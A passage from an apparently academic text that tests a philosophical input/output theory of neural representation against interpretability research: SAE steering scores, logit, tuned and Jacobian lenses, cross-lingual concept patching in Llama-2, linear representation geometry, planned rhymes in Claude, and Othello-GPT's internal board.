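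Ranking features by their activity can also miss some that steer well. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, point out that autoencoders often split one concept into several similar features. Their analysis suggests that features in such a group can have comparable steering effects even when standard statistics rank some much lower.

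The output-score filter may not transfer to other models either. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, tested it on AxBench with 500 pairs of concepts and features from layer 20 of the smaller Gemma-2 2B, and did not find the gains reported for the 9B model. They compared filters by the average quality of the steered texts as each filter kept more or fewer features. Their own filter, which uses descriptions of both ends of a feature, did 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than the output score. The output score therefore did about 6% worse than no filter. But the two studies also used different judges, instructions and rules for choosing the steering strength, so Liu and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the earlier one and not as refuting it.

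### Whether the profile reveals a dividing line

Of the measurements discussed so far, the depth profile comes closest to the signifier divide that Clancy proposed. Input features fill the early layers, output features fill the late ones, and few features are both. The low scores in the middle layers could correspond to the blurred region that Clancy allowed for.

Both scores depend on ℓ, a list of tokens from the output vocabulary. A feature gets a high input score only if it activates on tokens on that list, and a high output score only if it promotes them. If no token expresses what a feature stands for, it will score low on both, whatever its role. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that output-based descriptions may fail to capture features such as those for a token's position in the text. A feature for "this sentence is a question" or "the speaker is being sarcastic" could have the same problem.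 Arad and colleagues suggest that features in the middle layers play intermediate roles, but those layers might equally contain features with clear input or output meanings that no short list of tokens can express.

The high scores at the two ends also follow partly from the design of the model. The model normalises its final vector before applying the unembedding, so if strong steering adds a large enough multiple of w_i to that vector, the normalised vector points almost exactly along w_i. The model's scores then approach the scores from which the researchers made ℓ. A random direction would also promote its own top tokens, though perhaps less sharply. At the other end, some models, including Gemma-2, use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors into scores, so they begin with a vector that points towards the current token. A first-layer feature that detects "primary" is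 therefore likely to have "primary" on its list.

That leaves the fall in input scores as the most informative part of the profile. Late features in the trained models rarely activate on the same words they promote, although nothing in the design prevents this. This is probably because the model is predicting the next token, which usually differs from the current one. The scores are therefore good evidence that features in later layers are less closely tied to the current token and more closely tied to the next. This is a real change from input to output, at least for content that single tokens can express.

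Late features can still have an input description. Suppose a feature activates on the last word of phrases such as "she brushed her long" and promotes "hair". An investigator could state exactly which texts activate it, but its input score would be 0 because it never activates on the word "hair". Early features can also have an output description, since "makes the model write what follows 'primary'" describes the layer 8 feature well. The scores measure whether a feature's list matches its activating words or its promoted words. They don't compare how well the best input description and the best output description fit, which a test of Clancy's proposal would have to do.

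### Improving the descriptions of both ends

Liu and colleagues come closer to that comparison with a system called DAFI, in which a language model describes a feature's inputs, its outputs and how the two are connected. The system tests all three descriptions and revises any that fail, for up to ten rounds. They applied it to 250 features of Gemma-2 2B, 50 from each of five layers.

DAFI's output score has the same name as the one used by Arad and colleagues but measures something else. DAFI steers the feature in texts where it is already active and records the 30 tokens whose scores rise most and the 30 whose scores fall most. A judge model then labels which of these tokens fit the output description. The score is the share of the total rise that the description covers, minus a penalty for any falling tokens it wrongly covers. For example, if the rises total 10, the description covers tokens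 that account for 8 of that total, and it also covers a token that fell by 1, the score is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

DAFI tests the input end by writing prompts that should activate the feature and counting how many do, a measure called activation coverage. It also writes similar prompts that fall just outside the description and counts how many leave the feature inactive.

| Layer | Output score, first description | Output score, revised description | Activation coverage, revised description |
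|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.230 | 0.682 | 0.960 |
| 6 | 0.313 | 0.714 | 0.952 |
| 12 | 0.276 | 0.664 | 0.948 |
| 18 | 0.338 | 0.719 | 0.904 |
| 24 | 0.468 | 0.697 | 0.940 |

With the first descriptions, the features in layer 24 scored twice as high on output as those in layer 0. Revising the descriptions shrank the gap from 0.238 to 0.015. Input descriptions also worked almost as well in layer 24 as in layer 0. More effort on the descriptions should not have produced this result if early features had no describable output meaning and late features had no describable input meaning. Much of the difference between layers seems to have come from how hard the descriptions were to find.

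Liu and colleagues also explain why simple methods might exaggerate the difference. In shallow layers, the tokens that VocabProj finds often resemble those that activate the feature, so VocabProj restates the input. In deep layers, its tokens are closer to those that steering actually promotes. This is a problem for the scores used by Arad and colleagues, which treat VocabProj's tokens as the standard at every depth.

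Two features of the method limit what the small gap shows. First, DAFI uses the scores to guide its revisions and then keeps the best version, so the final scores partly reflect selection. A second judge model agreed with 87% of the decisions on whether an output description passed, but it was given the same evidence, so this check didn't test the descriptions on new interventions. Second, the score divides by the total rise, so a slight but consistent effect in layer 0 can score as well as a strong one in layer 24. Early features could therefore have describable effects on the output, as Liu and colleagues found, and still be poor at making the model write particular words, as Arad and colleagues found.

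DAFI also describes how a feature's two ends are connected. Among the 215 features with adequate descriptions of both ends, the two descriptions expressed the same concept in 29.3% of cases, different but related concepts in 63.7%, and concepts with no established connection in the remaining 7%. For example, a feature in layer 12 activates on text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. One in layer 24 activates on text about eligibility for a programme and promotes "apply" and "file". A feature in layer 0 activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", for no obvious reason.

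The percentages depend on where one draws the line between the same concept and a related one. Two researchers independently labelled 40 features and agreed on only 70% of these labels. Still, features with distinct but related concepts at their two ends turned up in all five layers, including the first and the last. They resemble Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at once. The eligibility feature would describe its context as being about who qualifies and direct the model towards words for applying. If features like this are common at every depth, there is much less reason to choose between an input label and an output label, because either alone would leave out half of what the feature does. The connection between the two concepts was somewhat easier to state near the output, however. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judge gave the revised statements an average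 of 4.28 in layer 24, compared with 3.94 in layer 0.

### What the weights read and write

Recent work has extended the idea behind keys and values to other parts of a model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split a weight matrix into many simple components. Each one has a direction v that it reads, a direction u that it writes, and a gate g that determines whether it is in use. If x is the incoming vector, a component contributes

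g (v · x) u

and the sum of these contributions approximates the matrix's output. The same matrix can usually be split in many ways, so Cao and colleagues link each component to one feature of the model's activity. The component is in use only when that feature is active. Their method works on models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion weights.

This makes "input" and "output" relative to a component, since one component reads what another writes, and neither direction has to match a token. To find components that work together, Cao and colleagues multiply two quantities: how strongly the first component writes, on average, when the second is in use, and u₁ · v₂, which is large when the direction the first writes lines up with the direction the second reads. They tried this on the task Munigety studied, in which GPT-2 small has to choose the name that appears only once. Without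 using labels from earlier research, they recovered components in earlier layers that detect the repeated name and feed a component in a later layer that helps suppress it. The meaning "this name has occurred before" fits the early component, and what it writes matters because of what a later component does with it. An investigator who compared the early component only with the model's next token could easily miss that connection.

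The product can also miss connections. In the three-bit network, d depends on q, which keeps it off when a and b are both 1. But if we count a unit as in use whenever it isn't zero, q and d are never in use together, so the product is zero. Cao and colleagues use the product only to rank candidates, and they check selected ones by intervening on the model.

Descriptions of this kind could be useful in the middle layers, where lists of tokens work badly, but for now their wording still comes mostly from the input end. To test whether a component has a clear meaning, Cao and colleagues show a judge model four texts on which the component is in use and one on which another component is, and ask it to pick the odd one out. To test whether a component writes what its label suggests, they find the feature it affects most and compare the texts that activate the two, so even the name for what a component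 writes depends on the texts that activate another feature.

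## Reading the middle of a language model with its output vocabulary

Lists of tokens describe few of the features in a model's middle layers well. Another approach turns a layer's whole vector, rather than individual features, into words. Every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so an intermediate vector has as many numbers as the final one. A researcher can therefore apply the unembedding to it as if it came from the last layer.

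### The logit lens

A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist introduced this method in 2020, in a post titled *interpreting GPT*. The name "logit lens" comes from the logits, the scores that the unembedding gives to tokens. We take the vector h at one position after some layer and normalise it, as the model does with its final vector. We then multiply it by the unembedding, U, and use the softmax function to convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

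p = softmax( U · norm(h) )

Repeating this at every layer gives a series of guesses about the next token. In a 48-layer version of GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the first guesses were often wrong but of the right general kind. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", one layer's guess was "oreceptor", and a later layer changed it to "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". By the middle layers, the model's final choice usually ranked near the top.

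Like Gemma-2, GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so before the first layer the lens returns the current token. After the first layer, the input seemed to vanish, and later layers gave nonsense or guesses about the next token. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from layers that resemble the input to layers that resemble the output, which is much how Clancy's signifier divide might look. nostalgebraist suggested that GPT mostly "thinks in predictive space", which would mean that nearly the whole network represents outputs.

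A later addition to the post weakens this conclusion. The current token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, out of about 50,000, so some trace of it survived. In another test, the phrase "when people say plasma" appeared twice in the text. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last few layers. The model must have kept the word in some form that the lens didn't show at that position.

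A residual stream of two numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the score for "yes" is the first number, the score for "no" is minus the first number, and there is no normalisation. For the vector (0.1, 5), the lens gives "yes" a probability of 55%. If the next layer adds the second number to the first, the vector becomes (5.1, 5) and the probability rises above 99.9%. The vector already contained the answer before that layer, in the number that the unembedding ignores.

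The lens also assigns a probability to every token in the output vocabulary for any vector, even a random one. So being able to read a middle layer as output words is no evidence that the layer stands for the output.

### The tuned lens

nostalgebraist offered two reasons why the logit lens works at all. Each layer adds to the existing vector, which tends to keep the same coordinates from layer to layer, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotations before the end. Its predictions would be identical, and the lens would return nonsense.

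Belrose and colleagues found that the lens does fail on some models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), they report that it gives no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They point to representational drift, meaning that different layers may represent the same feature differently. Their correction, the tuned lens, adds a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

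p = softmax( U · norm(A h + b) )

Training adjusts A and b so that the probabilities match the model's final output probabilities, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Belrose and colleagues found the tuned lens more predictive and more reliable than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters.

However, the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so it can reveal an answer that the model has not yet computed. In the three-bit network, a tuned lens on layer 1 could use q to return the correct "yes" or "no", although unit d exists only in layer 2. The logit lens can miss information in unfamiliar coordinates, but it doesn't have this bias towards the output.

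### From French to Chinese

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, chose the logit lens for that reason. They wanted to know whether Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was nearly 90% English and 0.13% Chinese, use English internally when they work in other languages. If a middle layer represented an English word before the model gave a Chinese answer, a tuned lens would learn to convert the English word into the Chinese one.

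Each translation prompt gave four words in French, German or Russian with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth word for the model to translate. After the French word "fleur", the right next token is 花. The English translation, "flower", is neither the word the model has just read nor the one it is about to write. The researchers chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read the probabilities of both words directly from the lens.

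In all three sizes of Llama-2, neither the English nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word rose sharply around the middle and then declined. The probability of the Chinese word grew slowly, overtook that of the English word, and jumped in the last five layers. The same happened when the model had to name an object from a description in Chinese.

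To see how much of a vector the lens takes into account, Wendler and colleagues defined its token energy, E. If u_i is the unembedding's vector for token i,

E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, u_i) over all tokens) / (average of cos²(u_i, u_j) over all pairs of tokens)

A value of 100% would mean that h lines up with the vocabulary as well as a typical token does. For the largest model, which has 80 layers, the measurements fall into three stages:

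| Layers | Entropy of the lens's probabilities | Token energy | Most likely version of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | Neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises to 30% | Chinese |

With 32,000 tokens, the highest possible entropy is about 15 bits, so the lens gives almost no definite prediction in the first stage. Wendler and colleagues call the three stages input space, concept space and output space. They suggest that the model assembles tokens into words and larger units in the first stage, represents concepts in the second, and turns those concepts into words of the target language in the third.

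This looks like Clancy's divide with a wide middle region. But the label "input space" rests mostly on the failure of the lens, which shows that the early vectors don't resemble output words, not that they stand for the input. The middle stage is also ambiguous. The input and output words in the prompts are different, but both mean "flower", so a state for that concept could stand for the meaning of the word the model has read or of the word it will write. In a correct translation the two meanings always match, like the two descriptions of unit d.

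### Why the lens returns English words

There are at least three explanations for the "flower" in the middle layers:

| Explanation | What the middle layers hold | Why the lens returns "flower" |
|---|---|---|
| English as a pivot | An English word | The model has translated "fleur" into English |
| Neutral concepts | A concept that all languages share | The concept lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one |
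| Artefact | Something that need not correspond to a word | The lens can only return tokens, and an English one fits best |

Wendler and colleagues prefer the second interpretation, that the model's concepts are biased towards English because its training text was. Token energy stays low while English dominates the lens's output, so most of the vector lies in directions that have little effect on the lens. Those directions could hold information about the context and the target language that an English word alone would not supply.

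In both the second and third explanations, "flower" is only the nearest available label. The explanations differ over whether the model uses the direction that gets this label. If the English word were purely an artefact, changing that direction should not change the Chinese answer.

The vocabulary seems to explain part of the detour through English. When the task was only to repeat a word, the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent rose together, whereas in the other languages the English word's probability rose first. Every Chinese word in the test was a single token, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour is weaker when the target language has its own tokens.

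### Moving a concept between prompts

We can also test what a middle layer holds without turning it into words. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, copied vectors from one run of a model into another, a technique called activation patching. In their first experiment, one prompt asked Llama-2 7B to translate "book" from German into Italian, and another asked it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They took the vector at the last position of the first prompt, put it in the same layer at the last position of the second, and let the model finish. Across 200 pairs of prompts like this one, the answers followed a pattern:

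| Layer at which they copied the vector | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

The last position therefore holds the language of the answer several layers before it holds the concept. If layers moved from representing the input to representing the output, we might expect the opposite order, because the concept comes from a word in the input while the language describes the answer. Dumas and colleagues report that parallel work by Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts. The order seems to depend on the task, so it can't mark a general boundary between layers that represent the input and layers that represent the output.

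Dumas and colleagues next copied vectors at the position of the word to be translated. The model then translated "book" into Chinese, but only if the copying began at layer 15 or earlier. After layer 15, the last position already contained the word's meaning.

This allowed them to ask whether concepts are separate from languages. If the vector for a word is the sum of a concept part, z_C, and a language part, z_L, then averaging the vectors for the same concept in k languages gives

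z_C + (1/k) Σ z_L

Averaging vectors across languages preserves the concept and blurs only the language. If the two were inseparable, the average would be a mixture that the model couldn't use well. Dumas and colleagues averaged vectors from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the probability of the correct Chinese word was higher than with a single source. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain. They also found the improvement from averaging across languages in five other models, including one trained specifically to be multilingual.

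This is good evidence against a separate concept for each language, but it doesn't rule out English as a pivot. If the model turned the German, Dutch and Russian words for "book" into the English word, their vectors would all contain that word, and averaging would preserve it. Ambiguous English words would make a better test. German "Licht" (the opposite of darkness) and "leicht" (the opposite of heavy) both translate as "light". The model should sometimes confuse their Chinese translations if its middle layers hold the English word, but not if they hold concepts.

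The copied vectors also show that what a state stands for can depend on its position in the text as well as its layer. When Dumas and colleagues put an averaged concept vector into a prompt that asked for a definition, the model wrote one about as good as if it had received the word itself. So at the word's own position, the vector can lead to a Chinese character or an English definition, depending on the prompt, and "this word means 'book'" describes it better than any particular output. At the last position, after layer 16, the vector leads directly to the answer and is much easier to describe as an output. These tests used simple words and did not cover concepts that belong to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

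### One concept, two directions

The logit lens uses the unembedding's directions to read a vector, while steering changes a vector by adding a direction to it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the right direction for reading a concept can differ from the right one for changing it. The hypothesis in their title is that models represent high-level concepts, such as whether a text is in French, as directions.

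They write λ(x) for the vector that a model computes from a context x, and γ(y) for the unembedding's vector for a possible next word y. The probability of each word is then

P(y|x) ∝ exp( λ(x) · γ(y) )

Park and colleagues call λ(x) the embedding. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains that this is the last layer's vector for the last token, not the vector the model starts with. Both directions therefore belong to the output end of the network, one concerning the context as the model has processed it and the other the words that could come next.

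Take the change from male to female. In unembedding space, its direction is what γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") have in common. In embedding space, it is the change in λ when "He is the monarch of England" becomes "She is the monarch of England". The formula above gives

log [ P("queen") / P("king") ] = λ(x) · ( γ("queen") − γ("king") )

so the unembedding direction works as a probe, because it measures how strongly the context favours the female word. To steer, we need a direction that changes this quantity but leaves independent concepts alone, such as whether the word begins with a capital letter.

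Suppose that in a two-dimensional space, the unembedding direction is (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for capitalisation. Adding (1, 0) to the context's vector raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises the log-odds of "King" over "king" by 1. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1 and leaves those of "King" over "king" unchanged. We should therefore read gender along (1, 0), but change it along (1, −1) to avoid changing capitalisation too.

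The two directions are related through the vocabulary. Park and colleagues define a causal inner product, a measure of angles in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Under their assumptions, one such measure gives

embedding direction = Cov(γ)⁻¹ × unembedding direction

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors. If that matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), which turns (1, 0) into (1, −1), as the example requires. Researchers can also change coordinates so that the two directions become the same. The main assumption is that in a word picked at random from the vocabulary, one concept gives no information about another that can vary independently of it.

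In Llama-2 7B, 26 of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested had a recognisable direction in unembedding space. The French–Spanish direction separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender direction did not. When they steered the model's representation of "Long live the" towards female, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

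The claims about geometry are less certain than these results. The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the perpendicular directions appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. One possible reason is that in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. Training also doesn't determine the angles, because multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix and compensating in every λ can change them without changing the model's predictions. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Two models related by such a change have the same representations if only predictions count, but different ones if ordinary angles count too.

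A concept's two directions both concern the same property of the next word, so they don't give the concept separate meanings for the input and the output. Park and colleagues don't cover intermediate layers, where the model may be representing words further ahead than the next one.

### A lens for words the model might say later

A planned word is a good test of output semantics, because it isn't in the input and may be several tokens away in the output. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, and tested this by suppressing the planned word and by inserting another. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) combines both steps in a single swap, mostly in a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

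Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from cause and effect. For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the vector at one position would change the final vectors at that position and all later ones. They average the result over positions and over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J, which they use in place of the remaining layers:

p = softmax( U · norm(J h) )

If J is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens isn't trained to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found that when a model had to work out an intermediate step without writing it down, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of that step.

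Averaging over prompts picks out states with a consistent effect. In the three-bit network, we can see this by flipping a unit instead of changing it slightly. Changing unit a from 0 to 1 turns "no" into "yes" when b is 0 and "yes" into "no" when b is 1, so its average effect is zero. Changing unit d from 0 to 1 always turns "no" into "yes". A lens of this kind would label unit d "yes" and leave unit a unlabeled. In a language model, a state gets the label "spider" if, on average, it makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later.

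That label doesn't have to match what the state does in a particular prompt. Gurnee and colleagues used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". When they swapped the vector's components along "spider" and "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5. They took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answers themselves, so the "spider" direction wasn't just another representation of "8".

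We find this state with the lens, through its effect on output words, but "the animal in the text is a spider" is a fact about the input. On a consumer theory such as Millikan's, the state more plausibly represents that fact, because later layers use the state to look up a number of legs, which gives the right answer only if the animal is a spider. We can therefore read a state with the output vocabulary without accepting that it represents an output.

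The method also provides evidence about the English words in Llama-2. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude, in Chinese, for the opposite of "small". The English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing these two with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". At least in Claude, then, the directions with English labels affect a Chinese answer, which is evidence that the English words are not purely an artefact. But a language-neutral concept of bigness would also get an English label if the model usually expresses it in English. The word "Chinese" appeared in the same layers, which is consistent with the model representing the concept separately from the language of the answer.

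### The planned rhyme

In the rhyming test, the model's first line was "The soldier marched into the night." At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "morning light" instead.

The new last word is weak evidence of planning, because the swap applied at every position and could have promoted "light" directly at the end. The change from "coming" to "morning" is stronger evidence, because it came earlier and prepared for the new ending. This fits an output reading better than anything in the three-bit network does. The state might pass Ward's stricter test for a directive representation, since it seems to represent a word to reach, and the model adjusts the words before it. A simpler explanation is that a direction for "light" promotes words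 associated with light, including "morning". Deciding between these explanations would require testing many couplets with rhymes that the model could approach in different ways.

Park and colleagues' argument is also a reason for some caution about these swaps. Gurnee and colleagues use the same vectors to read a concept and to change it. The swap does not change anything perpendicular to the two vectors, but directions that are perpendicular in the ordinary geometric sense can still be related in meaning. Other concepts whose directions overlap with "fight" or "light" could also change.

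### What the words leave out

There are more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of the lens's vectors could reproduce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and only in positive amounts. They call the set of states these combinations can produce the J-space. The part of the model's activity that lies in the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

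To compare the two parts, they took the vector for a concept from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name. Typically, only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance lay in the J-space. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to replace the item by swapping either part. They ran a similar test on questions with an unspoken intermediate step.

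| What they swapped | New item among the five likeliest words (%) | New answer ranked first in two-step questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own vectors | 88 | 60 |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59 | 61 |
| The part outside | 5 | 28 |
| The part outside, while holding the J-space part fixed | 0 | 6 |

The first column of results follows partly from the method, since the lens selects directions that make the model output particular words. The second column is more surprising, because in those tests the model never outputs the word that the researchers swap. Most of the effect of the part outside the J-space also seems to depend on the J-space, because holding the J-space part fixed removes nearly all of that effect.

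Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace, which in one theory of the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work, compares the J-space to the part of human brain activity that people can describe and control. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences.

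The rest of the model's activity still determines much of its behavior. In one test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the direction that the lens labels "Spanish" with the one it labels "French". Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Something other than the "Spanish" direction therefore controls which language the model writes in, even though that is a clear case of output content. An investigator who relied on the label would learn what the model can report about the passage but could be wrong about what controls its writing.

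Removing the ten strongest lens vectors at each position also affected some tasks more than others. With the broadest removal, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and find answers in a passage. It also solved mathematics problems much better when it could write out the steps, perhaps because the written steps then held information that the J-space otherwise would.

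The J-space has recognisable content only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. Before that, the lens returns mostly noise, and after it, mostly the next token. These three bands resemble the stages that Wendler and colleagues found in Llama-2, but the early band could again reflect a failure of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested for a change at the same depth without using the lens. They replaced the vector of a country's name at the start of the network with a mixture of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the activity changed fairly smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the depth onwards, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. The activity therefore does change at that depth, but it concerns the country named in the input both before and after. The change is to a single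 interpretation of the input and doesn't show that the network has started to represent its output.

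## Representations of a hidden state of the world

Clancy assumes that every representation gets its content from the network's input or its output. Researchers can test this assumption by training a network on records of something that appears in neither the input nor the output, then looking for it in the network's activity. Board games suit this test because a list of moves determines the position on the board without describing it.

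### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so the move that placed it doesn't show its current colour.

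In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in games of Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are occupied from the start. The model began with random weights and received only lists of these tokens, with no information about the rules, the discs or which squares are neighbours. One version was trained on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

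After training on the random games, the model's first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. This version's error rate on games it had not seen was 0.02%.

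They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares in every layer. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% in the best layer, whereas probes of this kind misclassified 26% when applied to an untrained network.

To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity in a middle layer, and again in each later layer, until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with the same number of the model's most likely moves, and counted the moves wrongly included or left out. The model averaged 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The adjustment also worked for boards that legal play can never produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59.

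*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the result with a story in which something that has only heard the moves calls out legal ones, and an observer then finds two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. The observer can see the grid directly, but the board in Othello-GPT can be read only through trained probes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that, because the probes were nonlinear, they may have computed the board instead of the model. The result for the untrained network shows that the probes couldn't have computed the board alone. But a trained network might supply useful information that only the probe combines into a board.

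### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely answered this objection by changing the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the current player's point of view. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy in the best layer, while linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" never got above 75%.

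The three-bit network helps to explain the difference. For a square with a disc on it, suppose one bit records whether the disc belongs to the current player and another records whether the current player is black. The disc is black when the two bits match and white when they differ. Unit d computes this same relation between a and b, and a linear reader gets no information about it from the two bits. Li and colleagues report that always guessing "empty" is right about 53% of the time. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would therefore be right about 76% of the time, close to the accuracy of the black-and-white probes.

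Nanda and colleagues also edited the model's representation of the board by adding a single vector to each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per case, and erasing a disc left 0.02. Without the edit, both figures were about 2.7. This is good evidence that the model itself uses these directions.

The form of the code seems to suit the output. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. A spectator would more naturally describe the discs as black and white. Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against imposing human preconceptions on a model, since the labels that seemed sensible to people had hidden a simple code.

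### Whether the board is just a function of the input

"Square E6 holds one of my discs" describes neither a move the model has received nor one it is about to produce. But Li and colleagues note that the board is generally a nonlinear function of the input tokens. A defender of input semantics can therefore say that the activity stands for a complicated property of the move list, just as d stands for the property that a and b differ.

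The premise is true, but it applies to every state of a network without random steps, including the final scores for the next move, so it can't show that one state stands for the input and another doesn't. We need to ask whether describing the activity as a board explains anything that describing it as a property of the moves doesn't.

When the model's internal state was edited to represent a board that no legal list of moves leads to, the model still predicted the moves that would be legal on that board. If the whole state stood for a class of legal move lists, the edited state would stand for nothing. Someone who thinks the representations stand for inputs can reply that each square has its own representation, which stands for its own property of the move list, and that the edit combines properties that never occur together. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain why these 64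 properties together determine the right moves, which they do because they describe the squares of one board.

The two readings also differ over what counts as an error. Suppose a player in a real game forgets to turn over a trapped disc and nobody notices. The list of moves stays the same, so the model's activity does too. That activity would then misrepresent the real board but correctly represent the board that the rules assign to that list. On theories like Millikan's or Shea's, the right reading would depend on which of these two boards explains why the activity helped during training. A computer generated the moves for the version trained on random games, so there may have been no board outside a program for the activity to misrepresent.

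A representation of the board doesn't correspond exactly to either the network's input or its output. Different boards can allow the same legal moves, so the board contains distinctions that the next prediction doesn't need. The board also leaves out distinctions in the input, because players can sometimes reach the same board by making their moves in a different order.

The model doesn't always depend on a complete board, though. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the model first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when there are few empty squares and more of them are legal. Editing the model's internal board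 still changed its predictions in that half of the game, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the model apparently uses both methods.

### Later tests of the board

Critics have continued to ask how much of the result comes from the probes. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) therefore compares models with one another. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, T5 and Llama-2, and learned a linear map from one model's vectors to another's. In the unsupervised version, they learned the map without labels showing which vectors came from the same position. They report up to 99% accuracy and consider this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier probes provided.

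It does show that different models arrive at similar arrangements without labels for the squares. But the vectors came from the last layer, just before the model chooses a move. Models that predict the same legal moves might have similar vectors there even if they computed those moves differently. The results are also weaker for longer predictions. After training on the full set of random games, all the models chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time when predicting one move, but between 2.8% and 6.2% of the time when predicting two.

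Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, keeps the probes but changes how to judge their scores. A floor gives the score that simple facts about the input already make possible, and a ceiling gives the best score possible from the full input. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

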